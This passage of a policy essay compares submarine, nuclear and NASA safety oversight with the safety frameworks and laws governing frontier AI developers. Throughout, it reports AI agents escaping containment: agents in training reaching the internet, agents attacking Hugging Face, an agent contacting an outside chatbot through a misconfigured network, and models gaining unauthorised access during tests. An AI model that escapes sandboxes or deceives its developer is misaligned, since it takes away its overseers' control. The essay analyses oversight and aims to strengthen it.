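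That claim is true, but it counts only certified submarines and so excludes Scorpion. Counting every submarine is fairer because the Navy decided which ones to certify and when. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in 40 years, so losing only one is very unlikely to be luck. But SUBSAFE may not explain the whole improvement. Submarines changed a great deal over the century, and we can't tell from an average for 1915 to 1963 whether losses were already falling before the programme began. If Sullivan is right about Scorpion, some of the earlier losses may also have had causes that SUBSAFE does not address.

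The programme has also drifted. In the mid-1980s, auditors found discrepancies and several certified components failed. The Navy set up an independent safety and quality office and appointed senior experts to review the programme. They found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. Two decades without losing a certified submarine had produced much the same attitude as at NASA. But the Navy investigated minor failures before they led to a sinking, then strengthened its checks.

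### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979. That December, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants in addition to the government's inspections. The oil spill commission studied INPO closely as a possible model for offshore drilling.

About every two years, an INPO team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each site. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. They examine both the equipment and how people work, for instance by watching operators in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want staff to just tick boxes.

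INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives (26 in 2011) in a private room and shows them every site's grade. Anyone responsible for a plant with a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. This prevents managers from hiding a bad grade from their chief executive in the way that NASA's managers kept the O-ring problem from officials above them.

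Financial incentives add to the pressure. Plant owners jointly own the company that insures them against on-site damage. Its staff can see INPO's grades, and it charges better plants less. An owner that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. The commentator Devanney argues that this made them, in effect, one another's insurers.

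INPO still needed years to establish its authority. Some utilities challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure worked after more than three years, with the help of a regulator that had the power to close the plant.

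The nuclear industry's performance has improved since the 1980s. Plants have fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by 2011 the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of what it had been. The oil spill commission thought INPO had helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too gently, and sees a conflict of interest in INPO's reliance on industry money. Plant owners fund INPO jointly, so no single owner can reward it for a lenient inspection, but all of them might prefer to avoid a scandal.

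### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking cooling water had made a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

The industry had considered this danger in 1993. It concluded that staff would notice a leak long before it caused serious corrosion, and the NRC agreed, according to the brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. NEI Magazine reported that NRC inspectors later found that evidence of the corrosion had been present by 1998. Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that the plant treated acid on the lid as "routine" and left a 1996 report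 about it open for about two years.

The regulator also missed the signs. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, found that NRC inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air monitors but had not grasped their importance. The NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

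In 2001, after another plant had found cracked tubes in its reactor lid, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC did not explain its decision for more than a year. Still, the extra weeks mattered less than the years in which nobody had followed up the deposits.

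A task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on the lessons of earlier leaks. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC was not satisfied with the owner's organizational changes until 2009.

INPO would also have inspected Davis-Besse while the corrosion was spreading, if it kept to its usual schedule. Its grades are confidential, so the public can't tell whether it gave a warning. The case counts seriously against the system, because the plant had its own staff, resident federal inspectors and visiting peers, and together they gave less protection than their number suggests. The industry and its regulator both believed that a leak would be noticed in time, and nobody had the job of challenging that belief.

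### How much three histories can prove

There was no control group of reactors operating without INPO. All three programmes began just after a disaster, so the following years were likely to look better anyway. Each programme also introduced many measures at once, while engineers were improving the machines.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board offered one rough comparison. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre, independently checks rockets before the US Air Force launches them, and those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checking may explain part of the gap, but the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on testing them.

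The sources are not neutral either. Sullivan was defending a programme he helped run, although he volunteered that it had lapses in the 1980s and that he worried about staff cuts.

The histories are better evidence of how programmes fail than of how many accidents they prevent. NASA's documents show its reforms weakening year by year, often over written objections. The Navy's reviews and Davis-Besse show that long success can make people less attentive even in organizations with much stronger checks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that NASA's renewed vigilance would "inevitably dissipate over time", so it wanted changes to the organization as well as to the shuttle.

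### What the lasting programmes had in common

| | SUBSAFE | INPO | NASA before Columbia | A frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the checkers' money | Officials outside the submarine's programme management | All the utilities together | Largely the programmes they checked | Mostly the developer, though some outside assessors take no fee |
| What follows from weak evidence or a bad grade | No certificate | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and possibly a shutdown | Managers could accept the risk | Whatever the developer's own rules say |
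| Who else checks | Auditors who also inspect headquarters | The NRC | Advisory panels that NASA could overrule | Assessors whom the developer admits |
| How fast the technology changes | Over years | Over years | Over years | Over months |

In both lasting programmes, people who wanted to keep to a schedule could not easily cut the checkers' budget or ignore their findings. Both also regularly reminded senior people what failure looks like. An AI developer could copy some of this with little effort. For example, every year it could have all research staff read transcripts from OpenAI's July incident, including the one in which an agent described the message board.

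Other advantages, such as a stable technology, are harder for AI developers to reproduce. Even with submarines, the Navy changed its safety criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. An AI developer may replace its main model several times a year, and evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

SUBSAFE also has a single powerful customer, the Navy, which commissions, certifies and operates the submarines, so a shipyard can't sell an uncertified one to somebody else. Nuclear plants have many customers but need a licence from the NRC. AI developers also have many customers, but no US agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors.

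AI developers also lack shared liability. A serious accident at one of them might damage the whole industry's reputation, but it might also send customers to its rivals. Suppose five developers agreed to split equally any damage above $1 billion from an accident at one of them. A $10 billion accident would then cost each of the other four $1.8 billion, which would give them a reason to inspect one another. The arrangement could also make a reckless developer more careless, because the others would pay for most of the damage. The nuclear insurer reduces this problem by charging badly rated plants more. To do the same, AI developers would need ratings they trusted.

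The oil spill commission found similar obstacles when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities, guarded their technology from competitors and worried about antitrust law. The commission still recommended a safety institute, provided that it was separate from the industry's lobbying group. AI developers face all of those obstacles, and a safety institute for them should also be separate from their lobbying groups.

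SUBSAFE's narrow scope may be its easiest feature to borrow. A developer can't yet produce objective evidence that a model is safe in every respect, but it can for a limited claim, such as that agents under test have no route to the internet. It could list every system the claim depends on, including the service that supplies software packages, and require a signed test result after any change to one of them. If a result was missing, the agents would not run. The claim would stay the same for each new model, but the tests would have to get harder as models got better at escaping.

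## Which AI developers have put such measures in writing, and which laws back them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have put some version of most safety-science remedies in writing. California and the European Union now expect large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leave most of its content to the developer. Frontier AI developers therefore mostly follow safety rules they wrote themselves, whereas the US Navy can refuse to certify a submarine and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a reactor. The strength of a developer's rules depends on their wording and on who can rewrite them.

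### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and explains how it meets its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Anthropic also handles legal compliance in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In the table, "binding" means the company has written that it will do something, "aspirational" means it has written that it will try to or expects to, and "absent" means the document contains no such rule. The labels describe the company's wording, not its legal obligations.

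| Provision | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may amend it | Binding: the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Binding: the chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal group | Binding: named officers propose changes and the legal department runs the process |
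| Notice and change log | Binding: publication by the day a change takes effect, with a log | Absent: the document has a log but no promise of notice | Binding: log and reasons for material changes within 30 days afterwards |
| Loosening because of a rival | Binding: board and trust must approve if the argument is important to the decision | Binding: four conditions | Absent |
| Reporting of deviations | Binding for "noteworthy" ones; aspirational on keeping lasting changes from adding much risk | Absent for the public; binding to track breaches internally | Absent for the public; binding to write a repair plan under the EU Code |
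| Scheduled review | Binding, but with no fixed interval | Binding: yearly | Binding: yearly |
| Outside compliance review | Binding: about yearly, on procedure only | Absent, except for security controls | Absent, except for security controls |
| Internal reporting of breaches | Binding: anonymous if wanted, with a choice of recipient | Binding: through a separate company policy | Absent, though staff can report incidents |

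Anthropic's rule on deviations is the most relevant to drift. Its Risk Reports describe its safeguards, and it promises either to keep to that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This partly serves as an exception registry, because somebody has to notice and record a departure. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and it generally reports deviations in the next Risk Report, which may be six months away. If it switched off a filter the day after one report and restored it a month later, the public might not find out until five months after the filter was restored. The rule also doesn't require a departure to have an owner or an expiry date.

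A second unusual clause in the policy covers Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. NASA loosened its limit for turbine blades for much the same reason. The clause is aspirational, and the goals are not hard commitments either. But Anthropic keeps old versions of the roadmap online and reports missed goals, so outsiders can check whether it lowered a goal after missing it.

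Anthropic's change log shows that a company can disclose changes to its commitments and still loosen them. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The explanation is reasonable and public, but fewer people can now compare the full report with what they see at work.

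A developer can also relax its policy without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and Anthropic has no rule requiring it to record these calls in the change log. Recording each interpretation and the reason for it would fix this with little effort.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that advises on launches, serve one-year terms, and the chair is also expected to rotate. Leadership appoints them all and can reappoint them, so the rule addresses familiarity but not dependence on leadership. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster", though the board can reverse leadership's decision.

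The same document requires management of change for models at the High level. Staff must authorize, document, test and approve all modifications to systems and infrastructure before they take effect, and must be able to undo them. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. These are security rules, and it isn't clear whether they cover switching off a misuse filter for an evaluation or changing a training penalty. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also gave safety drills lower priority and favoured continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Drills also test whether people know whom to call, though continuous testing may well find more technical faults.

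### When a rival lowers its safeguards

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It sets four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this

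The last condition, which is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, only slows one. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on an invented scale and a rival's scored 50, OpenAI could drop to 51, and then to 31 if the rival fell to 30. The least careful company would determine the minimum for everyone, and the only remaining limit would be OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk had not risen much. The requirement to acknowledge the change is more useful, because it lets customers, regulators and employees object.

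When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a particular release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of rivals. The four conditions do not expressly apply to that judgement, so a rival's behaviour could also lower the level of protection that seems sufficient, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

Anthropic deals with the same problem through its approval process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic judges that the industry is creating a high level of risk, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to push for regulation. This procedure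 makes the argument harder to use casually, but it does not limit how far safeguards could fall, apart from the protections Anthropic has promised unconditionally.

Anthropic has also made three commitments that work in the opposite direction. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. The first two commitments depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about what other companies are doing internally, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

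### What other developers have published

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in 2025. California's law requires large developers to review theirs every year, so details may have changed.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a corporate governance body must find a safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, Google extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and promised a review at least once a year. It also warned that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it lists no conditions.

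Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. A model's risk level depends on whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model might not reach the threshold if another company's model already offered the same help. This makes some sense, because withholding one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But it also leaves the threshold far from fixed in advance, since it can move when other companies release new models, without anyone at Meta deciding to relax it.

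Microsoft promised in 2025 to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and to have its Chief Responsible AI Officer review any change before adopting it. Its staff can report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and its internal auditors can examine how it applies the framework. Amazon promised a review at least once a year. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it would review its own compliance and let employees report breaches anonymously.

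In China, a group of companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed general safety commitments in December 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed risk management framework in July 2025. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published company frameworks comparable to the American ones. They may have internal rules, but outsiders can't hold them to those rules without seeing them.

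### OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence does not meet its standard.

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think a model's training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Three barriers separate the model from the internet, and OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to get through them. If the central system that can halt research jobs breaks down, the models' output stops automatically. This is the right default because nobody has to decide to stop the work when the safeguard fails.

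The first review takes place before staff use the model for real work. Once they do, the model has access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. To prepare, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves, and checks how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

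OpenAI runs more tests before release, including some by outsiders for the most capable models. It also reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. This is sensible if reviewers also compare the number of alerts with a limit set before staff began using the model.

The review before internal use may matter more than the one before release. Many safety frameworks began as policies on releasing models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. The earlier review also comes before staff depend on the model for their daily work, which would make the model harder to withdraw.

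The independence of the reviews is less clear. The Safety Advisory Group sometimes checks decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI's separate training guidelines add a dissenting report and individual vetoes. But OpenAI described the stage reviews in an explanatory document, so the amendment rules in its two frameworks may not protect them.

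The document also says OpenAI will investigate any safeguard failure, even a harmless one, and disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. OpenAI says it also looks for incidents itself. Investigating harmless failures directly addresses normalization of deviance, because these are the failures people get used to.

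### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish, follow and annually review a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and handle risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

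A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. Unlike a nuclear plant changing its technical specifications, the company needs nobody's permission, and the law does not say what counts as a good reason. Still, a published reason makes it possible to apply Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a company revises its rules after learning something new or after a rival's launch.

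SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the employee monthly updates on their response, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while fixing a package service might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still help if the engineer reported a legal violation.

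Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Besides events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met that definition. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a group report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

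Ziosi sees the main purpose of California's SB 53 as producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, then tries to verify what they say. For this to work, California also needs better evaluators. The argument is persuasive as a defence of a first law, but SB 53 does not require an outside audit. This weakens the argument, because for now the state relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

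### Which promises can a court enforce?

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer chooses which document counts as that framework. OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework. The four conditions on rivals and the extra safeguards for developing Critical models are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic says it complies with SB 53 through separate documents, so the attorney general may be unable to fine it merely for breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy.

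The two documents are not completely separate. OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves launches, and a court might treat those details as part of the promise. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere. Companies have a good reason to keep two documents, since a company that faces a fine for missing an ambitious goal may stop setting ambitious goals. But the promises that readers hear most about are probably the hardest to enforce.

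In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that these were missing. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, which it said this one could not. That may have been what the drafters meant. But if a company settles an ambiguity in its own favour just as a model is ready for release, outsiders can't tell whether it has clarified the rule or relaxed it, so OpenAI should have corrected the text beforehand.

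### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply yet. The act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also followed California's approach, according to Ziosi. These state laws may not all survive in their present form, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

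The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

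For drift, the Code's most important requirement is that companies assess each year whether they have followed their own frameworks. Signatories must identify any departures, explain them, and plan how to correct them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to writing such a plan only under the EU Code, not for California. The Code therefore comes closer than SB 53 to requiring an internal search for normalized departures. But the company conducts the search itself and reports the results to the EU's AI Office, not the public. Outsiders also see only a summary of the framework that OpenAI gives to European officials.

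The EU Code also calls for outside evaluation of many models before release and faster reporting of some incidents than California requires. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, which is too short to judge how strictly it will enforce the rules.

### How practice compares with the documents

OpenAI's legal framework, published on 28 May 2026, described the company's models as running "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means without free access to outside networks. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents in training reach the internet, but the people drafting the framework probably didn't know. The framework also described an incident response plan that included employee reports among its sources, yet the May sighting led to no halt. A written plan cannot help if the person who sees a problem doesn't recognise it as an incident the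 plan covers.

OpenAI had also written in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It designated Astra as Critical under the old text, while the rewrite, which Constantin says is to involve outside organizations, was still unfinished. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had used the word "expect", but it missed a sensible deadline that it had set itself, and nothing happened as a result.

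Accounts also differ on who does the work these documents describe. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Safety Advisory Group would keep its formal duties after a reorganization, but it relies on other people to run the tests and write the reports it reviews.

On 20 September, an agent used a misconfigured part of OpenAI's training network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. That is much faster than in May and June, but two and a half hours is still a long time for an agent to have an unauthorized connection.

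Anthropic has sometimes done more than its rules require. In July 2026 it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organizations during misconfigured tests, as Constantin noted. Under its rule on deviations, it could generally have waited for a Risk Report to disclose this. But it has not promised to publish the results of the yearly outside review of its compliance. In its published reviews of the Risk Reports, METR examines whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are right, which is a different question from whether Anthropic followed its own rules.

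### What independent assessments found

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's framework would make the company do. They classified the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and compared the risks the framework covers with a large public catalogue of AI risks. They concluded that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities.

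The framework's text supports the second finding. OpenAI requires "safeguards that sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but the chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision, which is a real check, but only if it chooses to act. The first finding is weaker as a criticism, because OpenAI deliberately limited the framework to severe harms and deals with some others elsewhere. The title is also a little too strong. A public promise can restrain a company even if its chief executive could lawfully ignore it, since staff and customers would notice.

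Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticised five frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. Their main complaint is that developers list the dangers they can foresee and treat everything else as acceptable. None of the frameworks stated how much risk would be too much or required anyone to estimate the total. They also noticed that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company will find it much harder to choose a pause if it hasn't set aside money for one.

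Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of risk, even rough ones. At NASA, management's estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle probably gave people false reassurance, but because it was a number, Feynman could show how far it was from the engineers' estimate. Collman and colleagues believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they would probably object to most honest estimates as well. The argument for publishing estimates doesn't depend on that belief.

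The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave low marks to eight AI companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba grades in the D range. The grades reflect a panel's judgement of many kinds of safety work, so they are weak evidence about any particular clause.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally failed to state how much risk they would tolerate, specify what capabilities would make them pause, or look systematically for unknown dangers. Both assessments came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's legal framework, and neither could test whether companies with better documents have fewer accidents. A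 company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in the 12 frameworks. Similarly, OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's rule on reporting deviations, and Anthropic could adopt OpenAI's fixed yearly review.
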